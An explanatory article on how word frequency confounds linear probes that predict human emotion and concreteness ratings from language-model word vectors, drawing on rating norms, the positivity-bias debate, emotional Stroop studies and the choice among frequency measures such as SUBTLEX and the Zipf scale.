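# Word frequency as a confound when probing language models for emotion and meaning

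## Probes, word ratings and the frequency problem

Probing tests what information a neural network's internal states carry. A researcher takes the numbers that a language model computes for a word, fits a simple statistical model, called a probe, to predict some property of the word from them, and checks the predictions on other words. When the property is one that people have rated, such as how pleasant or how concrete a word is, some or all of the probe's success may come from word frequency, because many of these ratings correlate with how often people use a word, and the language model's numbers also carry information about frequency. Good predictions alone are therefore not enough to show that the language model represents emotion or meaning.

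### How a word becomes a vector

A language model is a neural network trained to predict words from the surrounding text. It works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. For each token, the network looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) in a table learned during training. A stack of layers then recomputes the vector, drawing on other tokens in the text. The vector that a model assigns to a word is called the word's *representation*. Older methods such as GloVe, which derives vectors from counts of which words occur near one another, give each word one fixed (static) vector. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, a word has a different vector at every layer and in every context.

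An experimenter who wants a single vector per word therefore has to choose where to take it from. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, tried three procedures on ten transformers. They fed each word to the model alone, placed it in the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and averaged its vectors over 50 sentences sampled from web text. When a model split a word into several tokens, they averaged the tokens' vectors. Each word's vector had between 1,024 and 5,376 numbers, depending on the model. Vectors taken in context gave better predictions than vectors of isolated words for all 58 word properties in the study, so two probing results on the same model can differ because of this choice alone.

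### Norms

The other ingredient is a set of *norms*, a published table of values for many words. A standard source for valence, the pleasantness of what a word names, is *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas* (Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert, 2013). A lemma is the dictionary form of a word. About 20 people rated each word on a nine-point scale between unhappy and happy, and the word's valence is their mean rating. The raters first saw a few words that showed the range of the scale. The values of these words in older norms were 1.91 for *jail*, 5.07 for *industry*, 7.58 for *kitten* and 8.25 for *free*. Separate groups rated arousal (how exciting) and dominance (how controllable).

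The newer *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) is larger, covering about 55,000 English words and phrases on the same three dimensions. Norms for concreteness, the degree to which a word names something perceptible, work the same way. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) cites scores of 4.89 for *bicycle* and 1.45 for *justice*. *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data* (Hussain, Mata and colleagues, 2024) assembles 292 norms in 27 categories. These include valence and concreteness, but also word frequency, which comes from counting rather than ratings. A researcher can use any of these norms as the target of a probe.

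Ratings also contain noise, which limits how well anything can predict them. Warriner and colleagues split their raters into random halves and correlated the two sets of averages. The halves agreed closely on valence (.914) and less well on dominance (.770) and arousal (.689).

### Fitting and scoring a linear probe

A *probe* is a simple model, usually a linear regression or classifier, that a researcher trains to predict a feature from a language model's vectors. For valence, a linear probe multiplies each number in a word's vector by a weight and adds up the results:

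ŷ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the numbers in the vector, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, b is a constant and ŷ is the predicted valence. Fitting the probe means choosing weights that bring the predictions close to the human ratings. With thousands of numbers per word and only a few thousand words, ordinary regression can match the ratings used to fit it almost perfectly by relying on chance patterns in the sample. The usual remedy is ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. Fitting the probe does not change the language model.

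A probe has to be scored on *held-out* words, which were not used to fit it. Tikhomirova and Wulff drew 4,000 words at random, split them into five parts, fitted the probe on four and tested it on the fifth, rotating until they had tested on every part. They repeated the whole procedure ten times and averaged the results.

Researchers report two kinds of score. The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the predictions rise and fall with the ratings. R² measures the share of the variation in the ratings that the predictions account for:

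R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the ratings from their mean)

Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, and guessing the mean rating for every word gives 0. A probe that does worse than guessing the mean gets a negative R². When Tikhomirova and Wulff shuffled the ratings among the words and refitted the probe, R² was between −0.58 and −0.01.

*Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) reports that a regression from GloVe vectors to the valence ratings of Warriner and colleagues reached a correlation of .73, or an R² of just over one half. The correlations were .67 for dominance and .58 for arousal. Human raters also agreed most on valence and least on arousal, so valence may be easier to predict partly because its ratings are less noisy. Across their collection of norms, Hussain and colleagues found a median R² of .38 for vectors derived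 from text.

### Log frequency

Word frequency is the number of times a word occurs in a corpus, a large body of text. Warriner and colleagues took their counts from SUBTLEX-US, a set of norms based on about 50 million words of film and television subtitles. Raw counts are hard to analyse because they are heavily skewed. The rarest words in the valence norms occur once in the subtitles, the median word occurs 87 times, and the most common occurs 314,232 times. A small number of very common words raise the mean to 1,056, twelve times the median.

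Researchers therefore use *log frequency*, the logarithm of the count. In base 10, the three words get the values 0, 1.94 and 5.50. Each one-unit step is a tenfold increase in the count, so the gap between 10 and 100 occurrences is the same size as the gap between 10,000 and 100,000. A linear method can use this scale because a few extreme words no longer dominate the fit.

### Frequency as a confound

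A *confound* here is a variable that is related to both the representation and the target feature and that can by itself produce a probe's success. When a probe predicts a word's valence rating from its vector, the word's log frequency can be a confound.

Word frequency is related to both the ratings and the word vectors. Pleasant words tend to be somewhat more common than unpleasant ones, and frequency is more closely tied to other features, such as the age at which people learn a word. *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages* (2025) reports that the direction of greatest variation among word vectors typically corresponds roughly to how often a token occurs in the training text. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) likewise found that frequency influences the arrangement of the vectors throughout training. A probe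 measures the link between vectors and ratings, and their shared relation to frequency can produce that link even if nothing else connects them.

Suppose a model's vectors contain a direction that tracks log frequency and nothing that tracks valence. Pleasant words in the training set are slightly more common on average, so ridge regression gives the frequency direction a positive weight. The probe then predicts higher valence for common words than for rare ones. Pleasant words also tend to be more common in the held-out set, so the predictions correlate with the ratings there too, and R² comes out above zero. Held-out scoring protects against a probe that has memorised its training words, but not against this problem, because the link between frequency and valence is a real regularity of the language and carries over to new words.

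Word identity can confound a probe just as frequency can. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, describe a probe that predicts a word's grammatical category with 85% accuracy. Many words almost always belong to one category, so the probe may identify the word and infer the category from it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a similar problem with part-of-speech probes, which can pick up on frequency because it differs between parts of speech.

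Selectivity, a common safeguard, does not rule out frequency either. Tikhomirova and Wulff report it as the probe's R² on the real ratings minus its R² on the shuffled ones. The subtraction corrects for whatever score the procedure would reach on meaningless targets. But shuffling also breaks the link between ratings and frequency, so a probe that relies wholly on frequency fails on the shuffled ratings and keeps its selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property, which is too strong a conclusion when the probe could be using a correlated feature instead. Tikhomirova and Wulff are more cautious, acknowledging that frequency, age of acquisition and familiarity overlap and that their analysis does not fully separate them.

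### Three readings of a successful probe

A good score on valence is thus open to three readings:

- The vector encodes valence. It contains information that separates pleasant from unpleasant words even when the words are equally common.
- The vector encodes frequency alone. The probe then predicts the same valence for any two equally common words, however different their meanings.
- The vector encodes both, and the probe mixes them. It leans on frequency to the extent that the valence information is faint or noisy, because frequency then still improves the guess.

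Since vectors seem to carry frequency anyway, the most plausible explanation is often that a probe's score reflects a mixture of frequency and other information, and the practical question is how much each contributes. If frequency is only weakly related to the ratings, it can contribute little, so a high score must come mostly from something else. The score alone tells us very little about its source when that relationship is strong. Researchers try to separate the contributions with statistical tools such as partial correlation, which removes the linear effect of frequency from both the predictions and the ratings.

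The three readings support very different claims about the model. If a model represents valence, its vectors should place *banquet* and *funeral* apart because one is pleasant and the other is not. A probe that relies on frequency shows only that the model's vectors encode how common words are, which is a much less interesting finding about a model trained to predict text.

Published papers often give this gap little attention. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Representing affect information in word embeddings*, trained linear classifiers to sort words into high and low valence. Accuracy on validation words was 76% with vectors from BERT, an early transformer, and 85% with BERT vectors drawn from film reviews. They reasoned that if such predictions match the human labels well, the vectors can represent affective information. That inference holds only if nothing else in the vectors tracks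 the labels. More recently, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, derived a valence direction in the model Llama 3.1-8B from emotional texts and found that the positions of 44,728 words along it correlated with human ratings at .71. This result does not by itself show how strong the correlation would be among words of equal frequency.

Word frequency can also confound claims about *where* a model represents something. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that frequency was easiest to predict from early layers, and valence and concreteness from later ones, which suggests that their valence probes did more than track frequency. If a study measures only valence, however, researchers can't tell whether a peak in the early layers reflects frequency instead.

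### Decodable information and used information

Even if a probe demonstrably recovers valence after frequency is ruled out, the model may not use that information to produce text. Information is *decodable* if a probe can extract it from the vectors, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) and *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) both treat the distinction between decodability and use as well established. A vector can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A low score does not prove that the information is absent either, since it may be in a form that a linear probe cannot extract. In *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, Yonatan Belinkov observed that the meaning of a successful probe is less obvious than it looks, and that researchers have variously taken success to show the quality of a representation, or the readability or extractability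 of the information in it.

To find out whether a model uses some piece of information, which a probe score can't show, researchers have to alter the model's vectors while it is running and watch its output. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They computed a vector for each of 171 emotion words from stories about characters in different emotional states. For the 45 emotions with human valence ratings, the main axis of variation among the vectors correlated with those ratings at .81. They then added individual emotion vectors to the model's internal states while it chose between pairs of activities. Adding the "blissful" vector to an activity raised its score on a chess-style rating of the model's preferences by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it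 by 303. These changes are evidence that the vectors causally influence the model's preferences.

Interventions can still be confounded, however. Sofroniew and colleagues noticed that factors unrelated to emotion could affect their measurements. They removed the main directions of variation found in emotionally neutral text, but still expected some confounds to remain. Similarly, if a valence direction derived from word ratings is partly a frequency direction, pushing the model along it changes both valence and frequency, and either could cause a change in the output.

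## Measuring how strongly each rated feature is tied to frequency

Rated features differ a great deal in how closely they follow word frequency. Age of acquisition, the age at which people say they learned a word, correlates strongly with log frequency. Valence, dominance and concreteness correlate weakly with it, and arousal hardly at all. The table combines figures from Warriner and colleagues with figures from *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014), which studied how the words in a dictionary define one another. Both sources use frequencies from SUBTLEX-US.

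| Rated feature | Correlation with log frequency | Number of words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of acquisition | −.592 | up to about 30,000 | Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues |
| Valence | .182 | 13,763 | Warriner and colleagues |
| Dominance | .167 | 13,763 | Warriner and colleagues |
| Concreteness | .158 | up to about 40,000 | Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues |
| Arousal | −.033 | 13,763 | Warriner and colleagues |

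The word counts for age of acquisition and concreteness are the sizes of the published norms, so each correlation was calculated from at most that many words.

The squared correlations (R²) are about .35 for age of acquisition, .03 for valence and .001 for arousal. With almost 14,000 words, chance would rarely produce a correlation beyond ±.02, so the link with arousal is probably real, but it is too small to matter much.

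A weak correlation can still go with a large difference between the extremes. Warriner and colleagues report that valence rises by about two points on the nine-point scale from the rarest words to the most common. The word counts span five and a half tenfold steps, so valence rises by a little under 0.4 points with each tenfold increase in frequency. Half of the words lie within the lowest two steps. Words with the same valence can also differ widely in frequency. In *Positive words carry less information than negative words*, Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer (2011) give the example of *party* and *sunrise*, which people rate as equally pleasant, although *party* occurs 144.7 times per million words on the web and *sunrise* 6.8 times. *Dead* and *distressed* are rated equally unpleasant, but *dead* is thirty times as common.

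Several word properties besides frequency correlate with emotion ratings. Warriner and colleagues also correlated their ratings with older norms for familiarity (how well people know a word), concreteness, and two sensorimotor properties (how strong a sensory experience the word evokes and how easily the body can interact with the thing it names).

| Property | Number of words | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
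|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of acquisition | 13,709 | −.233 | −.062 | −.187 |
| Familiarity | 2,906 | .206 | −.028 | .215 |
| Ease of bodily interaction | 1,398 | .203 | −.143 | .172 |
| Concreteness | 1,567 | .105 | −.258 | .009 |
| Strength of sensory experience | 5,007 | .067 | .228 | −.044 |

Valence correlates more strongly with age of acquisition than with frequency. For arousal, sensorimotor properties are a more serious concern than frequency. In a set of 503 words for objects, arousal correlated with how strongly people associate the object with sound (.407) and with motion (.328). A probe for arousal could therefore pass every check for frequency and still be detecting associations with sound or motion.

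These correlations also depend on which words are included. Among the same 503 words, familiarity correlated with valence at .272 and with arousal at −.193, compared with .206 and −.028 in the larger set. The correlations also relate familiarity and the sensorimotor ratings to emotion, so they are weak evidence of how closely those ratings follow frequency. A researcher who probes for these ratings needs to compute their correlation with frequency on the words in the study.

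### What a single correlation hides

A correlation coefficient describes how well a straight line fits. For valence, the line fits reasonably well in one direction. When Warriner and colleagues plotted average valence against log frequency, valence rose steadily. In *Emotion and language*, Kuperman, Estes and colleagues (2014) plotted the relationship the other way round. They sorted 12,092 words by valence into twenty equal groups and computed the average log frequency of each. The most positive words were the most common, as expected. But the most negative group, with valence between 1.34 and 2.76, was more common on average than any of the next six groups, which contain milder negative words with valence up to 4.74.

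The two plots are compatible because only 0.7% of the words in the norms have a valence below 2, so they barely shift the average valence at any given frequency. Words this negative matter more in a study that picks its words for their emotional force. They make up 4.8% of ANEW, an older set of norms for about a thousand mostly emotional words. If a study compares very negative words with neutral ones, the frequency difference may be smaller than the overall correlation suggests, or even reversed.

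The near-zero correlation between arousal and frequency does not hold in every corpus. Kuperman and colleagues compared three. In a collection of educational texts, frequency fell sharply as arousal rose, since schoolbook writers avoid exciting words. In subtitles, frequency varied little with arousal, except for a rise among the most arousing words, and in online discussions it was flat throughout. Language models train on a mixture of sources, so the relationship in their training data may differ from the one in subtitles.

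In the norms of Warriner and colleagues, the link between ratings and frequency also differs between men and women. Women gave lower valence ratings than men to the rarest words and higher ones to common words, so valence rises more steeply with frequency in women's ratings. The same holds for dominance. Men rated common words as clearly less exciting than rare ones, while women's arousal ratings changed little and were slightly higher for common words. The overall −.033 averages over these patterns. The noise in the ratings also varies with frequency, since men disagreed with one another more about common words than about rare ones, while women disagreed less about common words.

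### The dispute over positive words

The figure of .182 for valence bears on a long-running debate about whether people use positive words more often than negative ones. In 1969 the psychologists Boucher and Osgood proposed the "Pollyanna hypothesis", which holds that human communication has a universal positive bias. They drew on several small cross-cultural studies. In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014) regard those studies as only suggestive.

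"Positivity bias" can mean that a vocabulary contains more positive words than negative ones, counting each word once, or that speakers use a typical positive word more often than a typical negative one. Only the second claim implies a correlation between valence and frequency, and it is more contested than the first.

For *Positivity of the English Language* (2012), Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues collected ratings for 10,222 words. They compiled the list by merging the 5,000 most frequent words from each of four corpora: Twitter, Google Books, the *New York Times* and song lyrics. Positive words outnumbered negative ones in every corpus, and by about as much among rare words as among common ones, which suggests that valence has little to do with frequency.

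Garcia and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from smaller norms in English, German and Spanish. Their measure was the *self-information* of a word w,

I(w) = −log P(w)

where P(w) is the probability of the word, estimated here from a trillion words of web text. Self-information is log frequency with the sign reversed, apart from a constant, so their correlation of −.368 with valence in English is a correlation of .368 between valence and log frequency. Using raw frequency instead of its logarithm brought the figure down to .222. Word length did not account for the link: after they removed its linear effect, the correlation was still .379.

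They also objected to the ratings Kloumann and colleagues collected online, arguing that people tend to give agreeable answers, particularly when asked about happiness. That bias might explain why so many words scored above neutral, but it does little to explain the missing correlation, because raising every rating by the same amount leaves a correlation unchanged. Warriner and colleagues also found a correlation of .919 between their own valence ratings and those in an English set of 10,222 words, the same size as Kloumann's, across the 4,504 words the two sets shared. The main disagreement must therefore have another source.

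Dodds and colleagues then extended the work to 24 corpora in ten languages, with 50 ratings per word and about five million in all. They called the positivity bias "strongly independent" of frequency. Their analysis used frequency rank, with the most common word at rank 1, instead of log frequency. Average happiness typically fell by about 0.1 of a point on the nine-point scale for every 10,000 ranks. Garcia and colleagues reanalysed the data using log frequency and reported a clearer link. In *Reply to Garcia et al*, Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2015) answered that the reanalysis had used the wrong words and the wrong frequency scale. The merged English list contains words such as *lolz* and *tweeps*, which are common on Twitter but very rare in books, so matching it to frequencies from Google Books gives an arbitrary sample of rare words.

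| Words | Number of words | Frequency from | Correlation of valence with log frequency | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish emotion norms | 1,034 | web | .402 | Garcia and colleagues |
| English emotion norms | 1,034 | web | .368 | Garcia and colleagues |
| German emotion norms | 2,902 | web | .325 | Garcia and colleagues |
| English emotion norms | 1,034 | older written corpus | .294 | Garcia and colleagues |
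| English lemmas | 13,763 | subtitles | .182 | Warriner and colleagues |
| Merged English list | up to 10,222 | Google Books | .105 | Dodds and colleagues |
| Most frequent words in Google Books | 5,000 | Google Books | .042 (rank, sign reversed) | Dodds and colleagues |

Every correlation in the table has the same direction, with common words more pleasant, and the dispute is about size. The choice between rank and log frequency matters less than the exchange suggests. Dodds and colleagues also report Spearman correlations, which depend only on the order of the words. Rank and log frequency order the words the same way, but in reverse, so switching between them cannot change the size of a Spearman correlation. The Spearman correlation was .201 for the merged list and .013 for the 5,000 most frequent words (again with the sign reversed), and this difference must come from which words are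 in each list.

Warriner and colleagues explained their own result in a similar way. Their list of almost 14,000 words covers a much broader range of frequencies than lists of 5,000, and it leaves out function words such as *the* and *of*, which are extremely common and emotionally neutral and therefore flatten any trend. The values from Garcia's norms are probably higher partly because their compilers spread the words evenly over the range of valence, which left fewer neutral words to dilute the relationship. In *Keeping it cool*, Warriner and Kuperman found that the link between positivity and frequency also varied across types of text, with more positive words in children's books than in films. For a probing study that uses the norms of Warriner and colleagues, .18 is a reasonable expectation, but the value could be much lower in a study limited to very common words.

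### Why ratings and frequency correlate

The most direct explanation for why positive words are more frequent is the Pollyanna hypothesis, that people talk more about good things. Garcia and colleagues add that positive talk becomes habitual because it strengthens social bonds, while speakers keep negative words for urgent or informative events. Their data fit this account but do not test it against others. On a scale from −1 to 1, their English words had an average valence of .048 when each word counted once and .314 when weighted by frequency.

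However, counts of positive words are an imperfect measure of how often people say positive things. *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews* (2021) found more positive words than negative ones even in negative reviews, in nearly every collection it examined. This was partly because negative reviews contained more negations than positive reviews did, and these often accompanied positive words. A complaint such as "not good" still adds to the count of *good*, so the frequency of positive words partly reflects how people phrase criticism.

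Causation could also run from frequency to the ratings. People often come to like something because they have met it many times, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect, and this may apply to words too. The ratings that Dodds and colleagues collected are evidence against a strong effect, which would make the most common English words among the best liked. *The* and *to* scored 4.98 and *of* scored 4.94, almost exactly neutral. Exposure might still slightly raise the ratings of words that already have some emotional content.

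Early learning is a third possibility. Children learn common words first, and early words tend to be pleasant. The published correlations allow a rough calculation. If frequency and valence were related only through age of acquisition, the expected correlation between them would be the product of the two links:

(−.592) × (−.233) ≈ .14

The observed value is .18, so early learning could account for most of it. The calculation is approximate because the two correlations come from different sets of words, and it does not show the direction of cause, on which the sources disagree. Warriner and colleagues think children probably learn pleasant words early at least partly because they hear them often. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues find it more plausible that age of acquisition and concreteness help cause frequency, though they accept that their data cannot settle the question. The direction of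 cause affects which variables a researcher should control for.

Some of the correlation may come from how people rate words. A rater who barely knows a word may rate it as unpleasant because it is unfamiliar. The differences between men and women are some evidence for this. Both groups rated the same words, but their ratings correlated with frequency to different degrees, which a fact about the language alone could not explain. The difference could reflect rating habits or real differences in attitude. For instance, men gave higher ratings than women to many words for weapons and sex.

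Finally, norms leave out rare words, which can change the size of any of these correlations. Warriner and colleagues kept only words that at least 70% of people in an earlier study knew, then chose the most frequent of them. The concreteness norms in the dictionary study have a stricter cut-off of 85%. In that study, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues had frequencies for almost every dictionary word, but rarer words were less likely to have ratings. They could not tell whether the missing ratings inflated their results, weakened them or helped to reveal real effects. Leaving out part of the frequency range usually lowers a correlation, and the comparison between 5,000 and 14,000 words fits that pattern. But nobody can check whether the pattern holds for words that raters do not know, because their ratings of those words would mean very little.

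These explanations can all be partly true, and each probably matters more for some features than for others. For example, early learning is relevant to almost every feature in the first table, while talking about good things has no obvious connection to concreteness.

### The emotional Stroop task

Psychologists who study reading found the same confound in experiments that measured reaction times instead of a model's vectors. In the emotional Stroop task, people see words in coloured print and name the colour as fast as they can. Many experiments found slower responses to negative words such as *coffin* than to neutral words such as *cotton*. The usual explanation was "automatic vigilance", the idea that threatening things hold people's attention, even when they are only words. Researchers reported similar delays when people read words aloud (naming) or decided whether a string of letters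 was a real word (lexical decision).

In 2006, Randy Larsen, Kimberly Mercer and David Balota examined 1,033 words from 32 published studies of the task. The negative words tended to be longer and rarer than the neutral ones, and people recognise long, rare words more slowly whatever they mean. Once they controlled for these differences, the negative words no longer produced slower responses. Kuperman and colleagues judge that this "critically undermined" decades of experiments. *Not All Negative Words Slow Down Lexical Decision and Naming Speed*, a follow-up by Larsen, Mercer and colleagues, puts it a little more cautiously, saying that they had found little evidence of a slowdown and that, if one exists, most studies overestimate it.

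Better-controlled studies disagreed about what effect remained. *Automatic vigilance for negative words in lexical decision and naming* (Estes and Adelman, 2008) still reported slower responses to negative words after accounting for arousal and several properties of the words. The delay was about the same for moderately and extremely negative words. Kousta, Vinson and Vigliocco (2009), working with 1,446 words, found that people responded faster to both negative and positive words than to neutral ones. Most of the words in both studies came from ANEW, which has a high proportion of extremely negative words.

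Kuperman and colleagues reexamined the question using 12,658 words. Their controls included word length, the number of similar-looking and similar-sounding words, age of acquisition, part of speech and the number of films in which a word occurs. They also let the effect of valence differ between rare and common words. Responses became steadily faster from negative to positive words. Valence made a difference of about 55 milliseconds in lexical decision among the rarest words, and little or none among the most common.

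Valence had a modest effect on lexical decision times. After removing the influence of the other controls, frequency alone explained 24.4% of the variation. Adding valence and its interaction with frequency raised this to 26.3%, a gain of about 2 percentage points. The same comparison gave a gain of 0.1 points for arousal. When people read the words aloud, valence added only 0.2 points. Larsen, Mercer and Balota were right that frequency and length had distorted the earlier experiments, but some effect of valence remained in a larger and more representative sample.

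Kuperman and colleagues did not get this result when they controlled for frequency but left out its interactions with valence and arousal. Instead, they reproduced the pattern that Kousta and colleagues had found, with faster responses at both ends of the valence scale. They attribute this pattern to the unusually high frequency of very negative words. People recognise these words quickly because they are common, they argue, and without the interactions this speed looks like an effect of emotion. The choice of corpus also mattered. Estes and Adelman had found that people recognise arousing words faster, whereas Kuperman and colleagues found that they recognise them more slowly. Kuperman and colleagues attribute the reversal to frequencies from educational texts, which make arousing words look rarer than they are in everyday language.

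Kuperman and colleagues also tested whether other aspects of meaning could account for the effect of valence. In a subset of 1,083 one-syllable words, they added controls for imageability, sensory experience, bodily interaction and the number of senses a word has. After these controls, valence still explained 1.1% of the variation in lexical decision times. Arousal explained 1.2%, twelve times its share in the full set of words. They attributed this increase to the selection of words, since one-syllable words are shorter, more common, more pleasant and less arousing than the vocabulary as a whole.

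## Choosing a frequency measure: SUBTLEX and its alternatives

The correlation between a rated feature and word frequency depends on where the frequencies come from. Many studies of English take them from SUBTLEX-US, which psychologists built from film and television subtitles to predict how quickly people recognise words. It does that well, but language models learn mostly from web pages, books and other written text, where a word can be much more or less common than it is in subtitles.

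### Building and testing SUBTLEX-US

For about 40 years, most American research on words used the frequency counts that Kučera and Francis published in 1967. Their corpus contained only about a million words of printed text, so the counts for rarer words were unreliable. In *Moving beyond Kucera and Francis*, Brysbaert and New (2009) found that all but one of the studies they checked in a 2008 issue of a leading psychology journal still used the 1967 counts.

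SUBTLEX uses subtitles because they mostly record people talking to one another. Printed text has usually been edited, and writers tend to avoid repeating a word. Most participants in psychology experiments also watch more television than they read.

Brysbaert and New downloaded subtitle files for American films and television series from a public website. Most files were extracted from DVDs with text-recognition software, which misreads some letters, so they discarded any file in which a spelling checker rejected more than 2.5% of the different words. This left 8,388 films and episodes with 51.0 million words in total.

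They tested the counts against lexical decision times. People recognise common words faster, so a better estimate of exposure should predict the times better. For each set of counts, they fitted a regression to predict a word's average time from its log frequency, squared log frequency and length. The squared term lets the curve flatten among very common words, where more exposure no longer makes people faster.

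The clearest result came from young adults' response times to 2,406 one-syllable words. The 1967 counts explained 32% of the variation and SUBTLEX-US frequencies 42%. A related measure, the number of films and episodes in which a word occurs, explained 44%.

The gap was smaller for a broader set of 31,201 words (57.7% for the 1967 counts and 62.3% for SUBTLEX-US). Word length alone accounts for more than 30% of the variation in these data, which leaves less for frequency to explain. Two other corpora did slightly better than SUBTLEX-US on this set: HAL, a collection of at least 130 million words from internet discussion groups (63.4%), and a corpus of books for schoolchildren (62.9%).

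HAL's advantage comes from long words, which are uncommon in subtitles. For three-letter words, SUBTLEX-US explained 51% of the variation and HAL 38%. The two were equal at six letters, and at thirteen letters HAL explained 39% and SUBTLEX-US 30%. Brysbaert and New therefore suggest using discussion-group counts for words of more than seven letters. Norms for valence or concreteness contain many such words, so SUBTLEX-US may not be the best choice for all of them.

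Corpus size matters mainly for rare words. Brysbaert and New calculated frequencies from increasingly large portions of a British corpus and found that a million words of text was enough for words that occur more than 20 times per million. For words that occur fewer than 10 times per million, the variation explained rose from 40.8% with a million words of text to 47.6% with 16 million, and barely changed after that. They concluded that above about 30 million words, the kind of text matters more than the amount.

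### Raw counts, logarithms and the Zipf scale

The same count can appear on several scales. The table converts two words from SUBTLEX-US.

| Scale | Calculation | *measly* | *play* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | occurrences in the corpus | 63 | 18,081 |
| Per million | count ÷ 51.0 | 1.24 | 354.5 |
| Log count | log₁₀(count + 1) | 1.81 | 4.26 |
| Zipf | formula below | 3.10 | 5.55 |

Raw counts depend on the size of the corpus, so researchers usually convert them to occurrences per million words. Van Heuven, Mandera and colleagues (2014), in *SUBTLEX-UK*, argue that this scale misleads people about which words are rare. Many researchers treat one occurrence per million as the bottom of the scale, because it was the lowest possible value in the 1967 counts. But about three quarters of the entries in SUBTLEX-US fall below it, according to a review by Brysbaert, Mandera and Keuleers, *The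 word frequency effect in word processing*. Nearly half of the effect of frequency on recognition times also occurs below one per million.

van Heuven and colleagues proposed the *Zipf scale* instead, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf. A word's Zipf value is the base-10 logarithm of its frequency per billion words, which is the same as the logarithm of its frequency per million plus 3. The scale runs from about 1 to 7. Words at 3 or below, such as *dumpling*, count as rare, and words at 4 or above, such as *dirt*, as common.

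A word that never occurs in the corpus has a count of zero, which has no logarithm. van Heuven and colleagues therefore add 1 to every count and enlarge the corpus slightly to compensate:

Zipf = log₁₀[(count + 1) / (words in the corpus + different words in the corpus, both in millions)] + 3

For *measly*, this gives log₁₀(64 / 51.07) + 3 = 3.10, taking the 74,000 entries in the SUBTLEX-US list as the number of different words.

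For any one corpus, Zipf values calculated this way differ from log counts only by a constant, which is about 1.29 for SUBTLEX-US, so correlations and regressions give identical results on either scale. Another common choice, log₁₀(frequency per million + 1), can change the results because adding 1 to the small per-million frequencies of rare words squeezes those words together. The distance between *measly* and a word that occurs only once shrinks from 1.5 to 0.34. Brysbaert and New warn that this can easily lose 5% of the variance explained. In a probing study, using this measure as the control would leave the frequency differences among rare words largely uncontrolled.

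### Contextual diversity, names and inflected forms

*Creasy* (full of creases) and *measly* both occur 63 times in SUBTLEX-US, so they have the same value on every scale in the table. But all 63 occurrences of *creasy* come from one film about a man called John Creasy, while *measly* occurs in 59 films and episodes. The two words therefore differ in *contextual diversity*, the number of documents that contain a word. On the logarithmic version, log₁₀(films + 1), *creasy* scores 0.30 and *measly* 1.78.

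Contextual diversity explained 44% of the variance among one-syllable words, compared with 42% for frequency. Much of the improvement comes from names. *Archer*, for example, has a frequency of 5.5 per million mainly because of characters with that surname. When Brysbaert and New counted only occurrences that start with a lowercase letter, frequency explained 45.3% and contextual diversity 45.5%, so the advantage almost disappeared.

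Names may not be the whole explanation. Adelman, Brown and Quesada, who proposed the measure in 2006, argued that a word found in many contexts is more likely to be useful in a new one. People may also learn less from seeing a word many times in quick succession than from seeing it at intervals over time.

Brysbaert and New recommend using the logarithm of contextual diversity to match words on frequency, and they advise against using words that are often names. Their file gives separate lowercase counts, which make such words easier to avoid. Names are also a problem for probing. People who rate *archer* presumably think of someone with a bow, but its count in SUBTLEX-US mostly comes from the name Archer.

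Researchers also have to choose whether to count inflected forms separately or together. In SUBTLEX-US, *play* occurs 18,081 times, *playing* 7,515, *played* 2,870 and *plays* 1,521. A *lemma frequency* adds such counts together. Brysbaert and New tried dozens of definitions of lemma frequency, using two corpora that provide lemma counts, and found no real advantage over individual forms for English. In one comparison, the counts of individual forms explained 60.7% of the variation in response times and lemma counts explained 60.2%. The individual form is also the more natural choice for probing, since the model's vector belongs to the form the researcher feeds in.

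### Matched words that differ in frequency

Zevin and Seidenberg (2002), in *Age of Acquisition Effects in Word Reading and Other Tasks*, showed how much a poor frequency measure can distort results. They reexamined experiments on whether people read a word faster if they learned it early in life. Words learned early tend to be common, so the experimenters had chosen early and late words with similar average frequencies in the 1967 counts.

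In one of these experiments, by Morrison and Ellis, the early words averaged 23 occurrences and the late words 24. But in two corpora of more than 16 million words each, the early words were clearly more frequent. In CELEX, which consists mainly of adult texts, the early words averaged 512 occurrences and the late words 301. In the *Educator's Word Frequency Guide*, which covers texts from first grade to college, the averages were 477 and 107. The gap in the *Guide* is even larger on the logarithmic scale, where a typical early word is about ten times as common as a typical late one.

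Frequency could therefore have produced the faster reading that the experimenters attributed to early learning. Zevin and Seidenberg examined five sets of words, and four showed a reliable difference in frequency or familiarity on at least one of the better measures. The fifth did not, and it was the only set in which the experimenters had found no effect of early learning.

Mismatches like these are likely whenever the counts are noisy. Words that people learn late are rarer on average, so a late word that occurs 24 times in a small corpus has often reached that count by chance, and its relative frequency in a larger corpus will usually be lower. An early word with the same count is more likely to be underrepresented in the small corpus. Matching the two groups on these counts therefore tends to select words with opposite errors. The same could happen in a probing study that matches pleasant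 and unpleasant words, and the probe could then rely on a frequency difference that the researcher believes is gone.

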